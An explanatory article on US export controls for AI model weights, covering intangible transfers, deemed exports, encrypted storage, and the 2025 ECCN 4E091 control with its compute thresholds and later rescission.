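# Export controls on AI model weights and other intangible technology

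## What an intangible transfer is

Export controls are laws that govern which goods, software and knowledge may leave a country, where they may go and who may have them. An intangible transfer conveys software or technology by electronic transmission, speech or demonstration, without physical shipment. In artificial intelligence, the item in question is often a file of model weights, the numbers that are set during training and, together with the model's code, determine the model's outputs.

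Suppose an engineer at a Californian AI company copies such a file to a server in another country. If the company had flown a crate of advanced chips to the same building, it would normally have had to file a declaration beforehand in the Automated Export System, which helps the US government identify suspicious shipments and, if necessary, confiscate them before they leave. The eCFR's *Foreign Trade Regulations*, the federal rules on export declarations, exclude "electronic transmissions and intangible transfers" from this requirement, so the engineer files no declaration and customs officers don't see the transfer.

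The engineer has still exported something, even though the transfer passed through no checkpoint. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*, an export is any "actual shipment or transmission out of the United States", in any manner. The Bureau (BIS) is the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the rules for civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses.

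Whether a transfer is tangible or intangible depends on how the technology is transferred, regardless of its content. In *The Challenge of Software and Technology Transfers to Non-Proliferation Efforts*, Bromley and Maletta (2018) classify exporting a CD-ROM of controlled software as a tangible transfer. They classify emailing controlled technical data abroad, or travelling to a foreign workshop to discuss controlled knowledge, as an intangible one. By the same reasoning, an engineer who flies abroad with model weights on a portable drive makes a tangible transfer, while emailing the same weights abroad would be an intangible one.

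### How an export control works

Export controls usually start with a list, such as the US Commerce Control List. Each entry on it has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) and one or more reasons for control, such as national security or nuclear non-proliferation. Model weights had their own entry, ECCN 4E091, from January 2025 to November 2026. To see whether an export needs a licence, the exporter checks a separate chart, which has a row for each destination country and a column for each reason. An X where the row and column meet means it does. BIS's *Guidance on reexports, exports from abroad, and transfers (in-country) of U.S.-origin items* describes this procedure and the two checks that follow it.

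One of those checks is for a licence exception, which may lift the requirement if the transaction meets all of the exception's conditions. The other is for licence requirements that depend on the end use or the end user. The exporter must check for these even where the chart shows no X. Requirements that depend on the end use are called end-use controls. For end users, BIS keeps several lists, including the Entity List of named parties, and in most instances sending any item subject to the EAR to a party on the Entity List requires a licence. This includes items that no entry on the control list describes, which are classed as EAR99 and can be sent to most destinations without a licence. If no entry describes the Californian company's weights, they are EAR99, and whether they need a licence depends almost entirely on the recipient.

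The exporter classifies its own item and may do so without help from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), but BIS holds it responsible for getting the classification right. A company in doubt can request an official classification. If an export needs a licence, the company applies for one and waits for a decision.

Skipping these steps can bring a criminal penalty of up to 20 years in prison and $1 million per violation, according to BIS's *Penalties*. The administrative maximum is $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The $374,474 figure dates from January 2025 and would ordinarily have risen with inflation, but the White House budget office cancelled the 2026 increases (Vought 2026, *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*). BIS can also bar an offender from taking part in any transaction subject to the EAR, which may be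 worse than the fine for a company that depends on international trade. As an example of how large a penalty can be when the transaction is valuable, BIS's *FY2025 BIS Annual Report* (2026) mentions a $252 million penalty on Applied Materials, a maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, for exports to a party on the Entity List. That case involved machines, and it is less obvious how to value the transaction when an engineer copies a file that nobody has sold.

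All this depends on the exporter's honesty and competence, almost entirely so for intangible transfers. Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, points out that national authorities see far less of these transfers than of shipments, so enforcement needs special procedures such as audits with digital forensics. He adds that some companies and researchers may not realise that they are exporters. For those that do, compliance can mean keeping a record of every email that contains controlled technology and of every upload to or download from a server, according to Bromley and Maletta.

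The duty also continues after the first export. If the company's server is in Ireland, the copy from California to Ireland is an export. If someone in Ireland then sends the file to Singapore, that is a reexport, a shipment or transmission from one foreign country to another. If the recipient in Singapore gives the file to a different firm there, that is an in-country transfer. BIS's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* defines this as a change of end use or end user within the same foreign country, so a firm could apparently make a regulated transfer without moving any data, by putting a file it already holds to a new use. BIS tells foreign holders that an item of US origin remains subject to the EAR however many times they resell or transfer it. The rule imposes obligations, but it gives the Californian company no way to get its file back from Singapore.

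### What weights are and why the file is worth protecting

An AI model is a program that applies a long series of mathematical operations to an input. The design of that series is the architecture. In a great many of the operations the program multiplies incoming numbers by stored numbers and adds up the results, and the stored numbers are the weights. A toy model with two inputs might compute

$$y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$$

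Here the architecture is the instruction to multiply and add, which anyone can write down in a minute. The model's output for a given input depends on the values of $w_1$ and $w_2$.

Before training those values are arbitrary and the outputs are meaningless. To train the model, the developer feeds in data, measures how far the outputs fall short with a single number, the loss $L$, and then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss:

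$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

The symbol $\eta$ is the step size. Training a large language model repeats this cycle many times, with billions of weights, on clusters of specialised chips. When training stops, the developer has a list of numbers that is small relative to what it cost to produce. A model with 500 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

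The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security rule that created the control entry for model weights, explains why BIS singled them out. Developers often publish basic architectures and supporting code, and outsiders can often reverse-engineer what is unpublished. BIS judged that this "may be significantly easier" than training a new set of weights. SIPRI's Brockmann likewise describes the underlying algorithms as multi-purpose and usually open source. Training new weights takes a large cluster of advanced chips and a great deal of data, and BIS noted that leading developers were increasing the scale of both by several multiples each year. Anyone who obtains the weights avoids that expense. BIS therefore concluded that it should control both the weights and the chips that could be used to produce them.

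The argument is sound within limits. It depends on the gap between the cost of copying a model and the cost of retraining it, which shrinks when someone else publishes weights that are nearly as good or finds a cheaper way to train. Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, goes further and argues that many controls on AI software would be ineffective, and that this is why US agencies had imposed so few. A smaller qualification is that a stolen file saves the thief the cost of training the model but not the cost of running it, and serving a frontier model to many users takes a lot of chips.

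### Five things that can move

At least four things besides model weights can cross a border without a physical shipment. They differ in what the recipient has afterwards and in whether the sender can take anything back.

A recipient that has the weights, matching code and enough hardware can run the model without asking anyone, train it further, remove safeguards that the developer trained in, and pass copies on. The sender cannot undo any of this. It can demand deletion, and a contract or licence condition may oblige the recipient to comply, but any copy the recipient keeps works as well as the one it deleted, and the sender cannot check remotely how many copies exist.

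Source code and training recipes (the choices of data, settings and sequence that a developer uses to turn an architecture into a good model) give the recipient the means to make a model, provided it also has the chips and the data. Like weights, they cannot be recalled, though a recipe for last year's model loses value as methods improve. Their legal status is also somewhat unclear. A control on technology normally applies only to information "required" for a listed item to reach its controlled performance, and SIPRI's Brockmann thinks that basic machine-learning algorithms would in most cases fail that test, even if the finished model would be controlled. A data set labelled and structured for one particular purpose is more likely to pass it.

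An experienced researcher who joins a foreign laboratory, or answers questions from its staff on a video call, can pass on know-how, such as which approaches fail and why a training run has gone wrong. The EAR regulate this too, as a "release" of technology through inspection or through spoken or written exchange. Nobody can take back what the listeners have learned, but an employer or a government can prevent further conversations.

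Know-how has often mattered most in weapons programmes. Bromley and Maletta reviewed cases of nuclear, biological and conventional proliferation and found that software and technical data often had limited impact unless knowledge and technical assistance came with them, and that even the combination often achieved less without controlled physical goods. This finding fits code and recipes well, but it fits model weights only to the extent that the recipient lacks the chips and the ordinary engineering skill to run them. A weights file is the finished product of the difficult work, whereas a centrifuge blueprint is a set of instructions for building something difficult.

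A model's outputs are the answers, program code or images that it returns. The recipient gets these outputs but not the model itself. The sender can refuse further requests but cannot withdraw outputs it has already sent. A single answer is rarely useful to a rival developer, but a few million can serve as training data for another model, a practice known as distillation.

With use, the recipient gets none of the provider's files. A customer may use a model over a network or rent computing power in someone else's data centre, and in both cases the provider can end the arrangement by closing the account. None of the other four items can be revoked this way. Closing the account ends only the access, however, so a customer who rented chips to train its own model can keep the weights by downloading them first. For a long time the law did not treat use as a transfer. WilmerHale's *US Government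 Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that a provider of computational capacity falls outside the EAR because it is not "shipping or transmitting" anything to the user, and then describes how a November 2026 rule departed from that advice for advanced chips.

### Artifact monitoring and activity monitoring

A government that restricts any of these can check compliance in two ways. Artifact monitoring means observing trained models, including where the weights are, who holds them and what they can do. Examples include auditing a company's servers for unlicensed copies and testing a foreign model to see whether it is a disguised copy of a domestic one. Activity monitoring means observing training itself, including the chips, data centres and workloads, and who uses them.

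BIS designed the 2025 rule to use both kinds of leverage. The rule was meant to allow the most advanced US weights on foreign servers only under stringent security conditions, and large clusters of chips only in places with a comparatively low risk of diversion. In November 2026, the controls on weights were removed by a rule that deals with computing power. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers of advanced chips now need a licence if they know that a data centre will give companies headquartered in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than a set amount of computing power, and BIS expects them to keep records of the data centre's checks on its customers. This is a fairly limited form of activity monitoring, because the records can show who rents the chips but not, by themselves, what the customer trains.

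More extensive activity monitoring would be intrusive. It could require inspectors in data centres or logs of workloads that companies regard as trade secrets, and governments that distrust one another may refuse both. Artifact monitoring looks more attractive because a finished model is a single object that inspectors can examine without having watched anyone make it. But it could replace activity monitoring only if inspectors could find copies that their holders want to hide, and work out from the finished weights who trained them, on what data and with how much computing power.

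## Deemed exports and the release of technology to a person

US export law also covers some transfers in which nothing leaves the country. If the Californian company shows controlled source code to a foreign engineer in its own office, it has made a deemed export. The law treats the disclosure as an export to the engineer's country, so the company needs a licence if it would need one to send the code there. The rule covers technology and source code, but BIS does not apply it to object code. Technology here means information, in any form including speech, that is necessary to develop, produce or use an item.

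### What counts as a release

Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release* (2016), an inspection by a foreign person is a release only if it reveals technology or source code. A spoken or written exchange of either can also be a release, whether it happens in the United States or abroad.

Access to an item releases technology only if it "reveals" that technology. In *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), the rule that introduced the present wording, BIS explained that a brief look at an item does not necessarily release the technology needed to make it. Theoretical or potential access is not a release either, because it reveals nothing. If an engineer's account lets her open the company's training code, the code is therefore not released to her until she opens it.

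Source code is roughly the form of a program that people can read, and object code is the form that machines can run. BIS defines source code as a "convenient expression of one or more processes" that a programming system can turn into executable form, and object code as the resulting executable form. For deemed exports, BIS treats source code like technology but makes an exception for object code, probably because people can learn how a program works from its source code but can mostly only run object code. The exception applies only to disclosures inside the United States, so emailing object code to Singapore is an ordinary export.

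Some knowledge falls outside the EAR, so anyone may share it with anyone. This includes published technology and software (except some encryption software), the content of university catalogue courses, and the results of fundamental research. BIS defines fundamental research as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared broadly, and for which the researchers have accepted no proprietary or national-security restrictions. A university group that publishes its training methods can usually rely on the fundamental research exclusion, but a company that keeps its methods secret cannot. As a rule of thumb, BIS suggests that technology its owner would not readily share with competitors is probably subject to the EAR.

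### Who is a foreign person, and of which country

A foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a protected individual under immigration law. Protected individuals include refugees and people with political asylum, according to the BIS *Deemed Exports FAQs*. Students, visiting scholars, tourists and employees on work visas count as foreign persons. So do foreign governments, and companies neither incorporated nor organised to do business in the United States. An employee who receives a green card is no longer a foreign person, so the company can show her technology that previously required a licence.

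For everyone else, a release counts as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. BIS gives the example of an Indian citizen who becomes a British citizen and keeps both passports. A release to this person counts as an export to the United Kingdom.

The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules for weapons and related technical data, are stricter. According to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a release of technical data counts as an export to every country where the person holds or has ever held citizenship, or holds permanent residency. The University of Pittsburgh's *Deemed Exports* instead describes the test as country of birth plus all current citizenships. Under either description, an engineer who was born a Chinese citizen and now holds only Canadian citizenship counts as Canadian under the EAR, but as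 both Canadian and Chinese under the ITAR.

Neither test is very good at identifying who will pass technology on. A new passport doesn't change an engineer's family ties or the pressure that a former government can put on her, but neither counts under the EAR. The ITAR cover her, but they also cover people who emigrated as small children. The EAR's test is easier to apply, though it can still be difficult. Four commenters on the 2016 rule raised problems with deemed exports, particularly the difficulty of establishing whether someone is a permanent resident of a foreign country. BIS agreed that these comments had merit but deferred the matter as too complex for that rule.

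A parallel rule covers releases abroad. If a London laboratory that lawfully holds US source code shows it to an employee of a third nationality, it may be making a deemed reexport to that employee's country. BIS exempts many such cases. One exemption covers regular and permanent employees who are nationals only of close military allies of the United States, if the release takes place in one of those countries. Commenters objected to the requirements for one year's employment, screening and record-keeping in these provisions, but BIS kept all three.

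### Encrypted transfers that are not exports

Read literally, the definition of an export would cover every encrypted backup that happens to land on a foreign server. BIS's *§ 734.18 Activities that are not exports, reexports, or transfers* takes such files out if they meet four conditions:

- The technology or software is unclassified.
- End-to-end encryption protects it, so that it is never in readable form between sender and recipient and no third party gets the means to decrypt it.
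- The encryption complies with FIPS 140-2, a US government standard for cryptographic modules, or its successors, or is at least as effective.
- Nobody intentionally stores it in a Country Group D:5 country. These are the countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

The sender and the recipient may be the same person, which makes the provision useful for storage. A company may also decrypt and re-encrypt data inside its own security boundary, for example to scan it for viruses, but BIS requires that boundary to lie within one country. A cloud provider with data centres in several countries therefore has to encrypt the data before it crosses a border. Data in transit over the internet does not count as stored, so a packet may pass through a D:5 country on its way. The ITAR has a closely matching provision for technical data.

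The Californian company can therefore store an encrypted copy of the model weights in Ireland without exporting them, provided it does not give the Irish data centre the key. Storing the same copy on a server in China would be an export even if nobody there could read it.

Running the model in Ireland is harder to classify, because chips ordinarily need the weights in decrypted form. If Irish engineers use a key to obtain the readable file, they cause a release to themselves, which needs the same authorisation as an ordinary export to them. If the company's American staff decrypt the weights on a locked server that no foreign person can inspect, it is much less clear that a release has occurred. A careful company would probably ask BIS before assuming that none has.

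Under another section of the 2016 rule, anyone who hands over a password or decryption key, knowing that this will cause an unauthorised release, needs the same authorisation as for the technology itself. This rightly places the legal duty on the person who hands over the key, but a leaked key can still turn a lawful foreign backup into a usable model at once.

### What weights are in these categories

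The EAR apply to "items", which are commodities, software or technology. These definitions were written for machine tools and compiled programs, and a file of model weights doesn't fit easily into any of the three categories.

Model weights can be seen as technology because the file contains information necessary to operate the model. BIS's examples of the forms technology can take include formulae and tables, and a weights file is, among other things, an enormous table. BIS took this view in January 2025, when it created ECCN 4E091, in which the letter E marks an entry for technology. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* describes the entry as covering numerical parameters and not necessarily the model's architecture or other code. The 2025 rule also waived the licence for deemed exports to some permanent employees, which would have been pointless if giving weights to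 an employee could never be a deemed export. However, technology is supposed to be information *about* an item, as a blueprint is for an engine, and weights look more like the item itself.

Model weights seem to fit BIS's definition of source code poorly. The definition calls for an expression that a programming system can turn into executable form, while weights are data that a program reads while it runs. People also can't learn how a model works by reading through its weights. Weights do resemble source code in that a developer who wants to change a model usually starts from them and trains them further.

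The analogy to *object code* is better. People write the training code and choose the data, an automated process runs for weeks, and the result is a file that a machine can use and a person can't read. But weights don't fit the definition well, because object code is the executable form of source code, and weights don't execute by themselves or come from a compiler. If weights were object code, a company could give the file to a foreign employee in California without making a deemed export, though emailing it to her in Singapore would still be an export. The same would be true if weights were some other kind of software that isn't source code. However, BIS defines software as a collection of programs and a program as a sequence of instructions, and weights are a list of numbers, not instructions.

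BIS could not have created 4E091, the entry that controls model weights, if it believed that weights fell into none of these categories. It has confirmed that information which does not meet its definition of technology is not subject to the EAR, so if weights were information of this kind, the company could send them anywhere.

Technology seems the most defensible classification for model weights, mainly because it is the one BIS has acted on. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) reports that the rule of 19 November 2026 removed the 2025 licensing framework. The case for the classification is therefore weaker than it was, because it now rests on the general definitions. Without their own entry on the Commerce Control List, weights would ordinarily be EAR99, and releasing them to a citizen of most countries would need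 no licence, whether or not they count as technology.

The classification matters for foreign employees who can copy the weights file, but not for those who can run the model without being able to read its files. Running the model reveals its outputs but not its weights, so it does not release the weights under any of the four answers. BIS's older advice on rented computing power supports this conclusion.

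### One employee and four acts

Suppose the Californian company hires an engineer on a work visa. She has no green card, and her most recent citizenship is of a country to which the company would need a licence to export its technology and source code. Suppose also that the company's model weights would need one.

In her first week she attends a design meeting about the next training run. If her colleagues explain controlled technology, rather than only discussing published papers, that is a release to her even if she says nothing. Much of the conversation will probably fall in between, because controls on technology normally cover only what is "required". BIS illustrates this test with a product that needs a licence if it operates at 400 MHz or above. Production methods A, B and C reach 399 MHz, and adding D and E gets past 400, so only D and E are "required". By analogy, suppose a control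 entry covered models above some level of performance. The company could discuss its everyday engineering freely but would need a licence to explain the one or two techniques that take a model above that level, and nobody in a design meeting keeps track of the difference.

She then reads the training code, which is a release by inspection and the clearest of the four cases. The release happens when she opens the files, even if the company gave her access on her first day.

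Next she copies a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, to her laptop. If weights are technology or source code, this is a release even though she can't read billions of numbers. The deemed-export rule also covers "otherwise transferring" technology, and BIS says that a person who uses a password to transfer technology to herself has caused a release. If weights are object code, the copy is not a deemed export, but flying home with the laptop is an ordinary export. If the copy is properly encrypted and she has no key, nothing has been released to her.

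Finally, she types a question into the model. Under the ordinary definitions, this releases no weights, though it could release training code if the model's answer included part of it. The Commerce Department can also go beyond the ordinary definitions. The National Law Review reports that in June 2026 the department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models for all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees.

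With a green card, she could have done all four in California without making a deemed export.

### Know-how that leaves with the employee

The engineer resigns after two years and joins a laboratory in her home country. Any licence the company obtained for her covered what she learned in California. If she explains controlled methods to her new colleagues, those are new releases and may need their own licence. The standard first condition on BIS licences prohibits the holder from reexporting or transferring the items without authorisation.

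Until 2016 the regulations dealt with this directly. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) listed the application abroad of "personal knowledge or technical experience acquired in the United States" as a separate kind of release. BIS first proposed to keep a clarified version, then dropped it, reasoning that inspection and spoken or written exchange already covered the same conduct. That is mostly right, since it is hard to be useful to a research team without telling it anything, but it is less clear whether the current rules cover an engineer who makes good decisions and never explains them.

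American employees are in a similar position once they go abroad. The EAR, unlike the ITAR, do not control services as such. When BIS set this out in 2016, the main exception was for US persons who support missile, biological or chemical weapons activities in certain countries. An American who takes a job at a foreign AI laboratory therefore doesn't need a licence for the work itself, only for any controlled technology she releases while doing it.

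### Who is liable

No customs officer is present when a colleague reads code, so the company is responsible for applying for a licence before the release. BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024) cover these applications. A company that releases the technology without applying faces the same civil and criminal penalties as it would for an ordinary export.

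Anyone who causes a release is liable for it, even if they did not know that the technology needed a licence. This applies to an engineer who uses her password to download controlled technology and to a foreign hacker who steals it. The victim of a theft, such as a laboratory whose weights are stolen by a hacker, has not exported the technology and is not liable, unless it conspired with the thief or stored the technology where it knew the thief would get it.

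A person who supplies a password is liable only if they do so with knowledge, but BIS defines knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable, and it may infer that awareness from conscious disregard or wilful avoidance of the facts. A company therefore can't avoid liability by giving all its staff access to its training code and declining to find out which of them are foreign persons.

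### Whether the rule is worth its cost

The case for the rule is that people take know-how with them when they change jobs or countries. Without the rule, a foreign company that could not get a licence to import a training recipe could arrange for an employee to be hired in California and learn it there. Bromley and Maletta found that software and data often had limited impact in weapons programmes without accompanying expertise, which supports this argument.

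The deemed export rule governs the first disclosure and can do little about later ones. It also sorts people by immigration status, which is a weak guide to what they will do. A permanent resident who intends to pass on everything she learns is exempt, and so is an American who is about to be recruited abroad. The best reply is that knowledge can't be taken back once it is released, and a licence requirement at least gives the government a chance to refuse the riskiest releases beforehand.

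The main argument against the rule is that it hinders recruitment. A foreign researcher may have to wait for a licence, which BIS can refuse, before reading code that an American colleague can read on the first day. A laboratory will be tempted to hire someone else or to keep her away from the interesting work, and a good researcher with other offers may go to a competitor abroad, which is what export controls exist to prevent. Cremean notes that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, requires regulators to consider how controls on emerging technologies affect their development in the United States.

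Defenders can point out that the rule exempts permanent residents, refugees and published research, and that technology without an entry on the control list rarely needs a licence. The 2025 waiver for some permanent employees suggests that BIS took the burden seriously too. The list currently has no entry for model weights, so the burden on AI laboratories is probably modest, but it would grow quickly if BIS added one without a similar waiver.

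The other objection is that the rule relies on companies to police themselves. This is less of a problem for files, because a laboratory that wants to protect its weights from competitors already has reason to restrict access and log downloads, and an investigator can check the logs. A conversation in a meeting room leaves no record unless someone takes notes. The rule is therefore harder to enforce against the transfer of know-how than against the copying of checkpoints, even though controlling know-how is the best reason for having the rule.

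## The January 2025 control on closed model weights and its rescission

ECCN 4E091, the control-list entry for model weights, would have imposed the first export controls on AI model weights, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls*. BIS published it on 15 January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which dealt mostly with chips. Companies had until 15 May to comply, but on 13 May BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It deleted the entry in November 2026. A government that wanted to control weights again would probably start from the entry's text.

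### What the entry covered

The entry covered the "parameters" of closed-weight models trained with $10^{26}$ or more operations. BIS defined parameters as any value that a model learns during training.

The count of operations included later training such as fine-tuning, but not collecting and preparing the data. A company therefore couldn't stay under the threshold by training in stages. If it used $9 \times 10^{25}$ operations for the initial run and $2 \times 10^{25}$ for fine-tuning, the total was $1.1 \times 10^{26}$ and the entry applied.

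Suppose a company runs 20,000 chips together, each sustaining $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second. The cluster would perform $8 \times 10^{18}$ operations per second and take about 145 days to reach $10^{26}$ operations. This fits BIS's statement that training an advanced model takes thousands of advanced chips and several months or more.

BIS set the threshold to cover the next generation of models. It thought controlling smaller ones would be pointless, because their weights were already stored on servers around the world and foreign developers had comparable models. It chose training compute as a reasonable proxy for what a model can do, and said it would consider better measures if they appeared.

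### Who needed a licence

The entry required a licence for every destination, including close allies. How BIS would treat an application depended on where the recipient had its headquarters. BIS listed 19 places: the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and eleven other European countries. The list left out Israel, India and several NATO members, such as Poland and Portugal.

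BIS would presume denial of a licence if the recipient's headquarters or ultimate parent company was outside the list. In one passage it wrote that it would presume denial for every application, but the operative text is narrower. BIS justified this strictness by saying that a single diversion could give a terrorist group permanent access to everything the model can do, and that a leak would be hard to contain because weights are so easy to copy.

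Companies headquartered in the listed places would rarely have had to apply, because BIS created a licence exception for them called Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA), the only exception available for weights. AIA let an exporter send weights to these companies anywhere except Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, if the recipient stored them in a facility that met three of the security guidelines BIS had written for approved data centres.

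The storage condition applied even inside an allied country. If the Californian company from the earlier examples copied its weights to its own server in Ireland, it needed no licence as long as the facility met the guidelines. It could do the same in Brazil. But if an Indian company owned the server in Ireland, even one in the same building, the transfer needed a licence, which BIS would presumably deny.

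This is a sensible way to draw the line if the main worry is who controls the file. It does less to prevent theft, for which the storage condition mattered more than the location of the owner's headquarters. BIS gave companies until 15 January 2026 to meet the three guidelines, eight months longer than for the rest of the rule. Until then, they could apparently have used the exception without meeting them.

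The rule also waived the licence for some deemed exports. A company headquartered in a listed place could give weights to its permanent regular employees, whatever their nationality. Contractors also qualified if they had a long-term relationship with the company and worked full time and exclusively for it, under its direction, but short-term visitors did not. Because the United States is on the list, an engineer on a work visa could have copied a checkpoint to her laptop in California without a licence. Flying home with it would still have been an export, and a laptop is not secure storage. The waiver spared AI laboratories much paperwork and delay in hiring, but it also exempted the people with the easiest access to the weights.

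### Foreign models trained on US-controlled chips

BIS also wanted to control models trained outside the United States, since they are as dangerous in the wrong hands as American ones. It therefore added a foreign direct product rule, § 734.9(l). Rules of this type extend US jurisdiction to items made abroad with US-controlled technology or equipment.

For weights, BIS treated the data centre as a factory, with the chips and servers as its "major components". If those components were on the US control list, any weights above the threshold produced there were subject to the EAR, wherever they were sent. Many of the chips are made outside the United States, but a separate foreign-product rule covers them because US technology was used to design or manufacture them, and US jurisdiction over the chips then extended to the weights.

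A French company that trained a closed model in France on such chips, using $2 \times 10^{26}$ operations, could have sent the weights to its own subsidiary in Brazil under AIA if they were suitably stored. To send them to a Brazilian bank, it would have needed a US licence, and its application would have faced a presumption of denial. Fine-tuning the model afterwards on chips outside US control would not have changed this, because BIS specified that later training did not remove the weights from its jurisdiction.

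In theory, this covered almost every frontier model in the world, since BIS believed that nobody could train a model above the threshold without advanced chips and found that many foreign developers used chips made with US technology. But BIS would have had the most leverage over companies that wanted to keep buying those chips. A company that already had enough of them, or had smuggled them, would have had little reason to ask BIS for permission to transfer model weights. BIS would also have had to find out which chips a developer had used to train its model.

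### The limits tied to open models

The entry excluded published weights, however much computation had gone into training them. It also excluded the weights of any closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to train a model as capable as the best published one.

Write $C$ for the number of operations used to train a closed model, and $F$ for the number needed to match the best published model. The entry then controlled the closed model only if

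$$C \geq \max(10^{26}, F)$$

In January 2025, BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, so the outcome presumably depended on the fixed threshold in most cases. As open models improved, $F$ could exceed that threshold. The following examples use invented figures.

| Closed model | $C$ | $F$ | Controlled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-sized model | $8 \times 10^{25}$ | $4 \times 10^{25}$ | No, below $10^{26}$ |
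| Frontier model | $3 \times 10^{26}$ | $4 \times 10^{25}$ | Yes |
| The same model, after larger open models appear | $3 \times 10^{26}$ | $4 \times 10^{26}$ | No, below $F$ |
| Its successor | $1 \times 10^{27}$ | $4 \times 10^{26}$ | Yes |

A developer would have had to determine $F$ or rely on someone who had. BIS said that capability should be judged by "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks". A company could classify its own model using BIS guidance or a technical opinion from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or it could ask BIS for a ruling.

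BIS said this exclusion was meant to free closed models that are less powerful than the best open one, but its test counts training operations, so it can control a weaker model or free a stronger one. If a wasteful laboratory uses $2 \times 10^{26}$ operations to train a model that scores below an open model, and $F$ is only $8 \times 10^{25}$, the entry controls the closed model even though anyone can download a better one. If an efficient laboratory uses $1.5 \times 10^{26}$ operations to train a model that beats the best open one, and $F$ is $3 \times 10^{26}$, the weights can be exported anywhere, subject to the usual checks on end use and end user.

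The efficient laboratory is plausible, since BIS itself wrote that closed developers had proprietary methods that gave them more capability from the same computing resources. If $F$ were calculated with the best methods anyone has, the efficient laboratory's own success would lower the number, but neither an open developer nor a rival could have done that calculation because those methods are trade secrets.

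### A closed model built on an open one

Many companies train published weights further on private data without publishing the result. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wanted to exempt small amounts of such training. In its explanation of the rule, BIS put the limit at $2 \times 10^{25}$ additional operations or 25 percent of the operations "defined in Note 2", whichever is higher. Law firms have summarised the test as $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ additional operations or 25 percent of the total. The explanation is not law, and the wording of the list entry would prevail if the two conflicted.

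In the law firms' version, the absolute figure can never decide a case that matters. If $T$ is the total, including the additional training, a model only comes within the entry when $T \geq 10^{26}$, and then

$$0.25\,T \geq 2.5 \times 10^{25}$$

The percentage therefore always allows at least as much as the absolute figure. Below $10^{26}$, the absolute figure could change the calculation, but nobody needs an exclusion there.

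The wording in BIS's explanation gives a different answer, because Note 2 is the provision about $F$. Read literally, it allows additional training of up to

$$\max(2 \times 10^{25},\ 0.25\,F)$$

and the absolute figure decides whenever $F$ is below $8 \times 10^{25}$. Suppose a company takes an open model trained with $9 \times 10^{25}$ operations and adds $1.8 \times 10^{25}$, for a total of $1.08 \times 10^{26}$. Methods have improved since the open model came out, so $F$ is only $6 \times 10^{25}$. A quarter of that is $1.5 \times 10^{25}$, which is too little to cover the additional training, but $2 \times 10^{25}$ is enough. The entry doesn't apply, and only the absolute figure saves the company.

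With larger models, the two versions can give opposite results. Suppose the open model took $4 \times 10^{26}$ operations, $F$ is also $4 \times 10^{26}$, and the company adds $1.2 \times 10^{26}$. The law firms' version would exempt the model, because 25% of the $5.2 \times 10^{26}$ total is $1.3 \times 10^{26}$. On the literal reading, the entry controls the model, because a quarter of $F$ is $1 \times 10^{26}$, and BIS would presume denial for recipients from most countries.

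BIS said that it meant to exempt "a relatively small amount" of further training. In this last example, even the stricter reading would have let a company add $10^{26}$ operations, the same amount that brought a model under control. Because the allowance was tied to open models, it would have grown as they did, moving further from the small amount BIS described.

### Why published information escapes control

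The exclusion for published weights comes from the EAR's general exclusion of published information. Under 15 CFR 734.7, unclassified technology or software counts as published when it is available to the public without restrictions on further dissemination, for instance on a public website.

The Californian company would have needed a licence to send its weights to one bank in Brazil, and BIS would have presumed denial, but it could have posted the same weights online for anyone to download, including the Chinese army, without a licence. Few companies would give away a model that was expensive to train just to avoid applying for a licence, so this was probably less of a loophole than it looks. But the control depended on developers wanting to keep their weights secret.

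The phrase "without restrictions" also leaves some doubt about whether open-weight models released with conditions count as published. A licence that only asks for attribution seems compatible with that, but it is harder to argue that the weights are published if the developer approves each download by hand or forbids users to pass copies on.

The exclusion exists partly because it makes no sense to require a licence for something the recipient can download anyway, and partly to protect freedom of speech. The main disputes about freedom of speech concerned encryption in the 1990s. In 1994 the State Department, which then controlled encryption as a munition, told the engineer Phil Karn that he could export a cryptography textbook but needed a licence to export a floppy disk containing source code printed in the book.

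Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as a graduate student at Berkeley, and in 1995 he sued for the right to publish it. By the time the case reached the federal appeals court for the western states, the Commerce Department had taken over the controls. A panel of that court ruled for Bernstein in May 1999, holding that source code of this kind was expression and that the licensing system was a prior restraint, meaning that people needed official permission before they could speak. The court then withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case.

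The larger panel never ruled, because in January 2000 the government relaxed the rules and let people post encryption source code online after notifying the authorities. In April, in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger, another federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. It sent the case back without deciding whether the controls might still be justified.

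These cases give a publisher of weights limited support. The judges relied on the fact that programmers read source code and use it to exchange ideas, whereas nobody reads billions of parameters. A publisher could answer that researchers study weights with software and learn from them, much as they do with other scientific data, but a court might well see the file as closer to a machine than to an article.

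The encryption dispute also shows that the exclusion can change. In the late 1990s the regulations controlled encryption software even after someone had made it public, and BIS could try to write a similar exception for weights. It would then face a lawsuit whose outcome is hard to predict.

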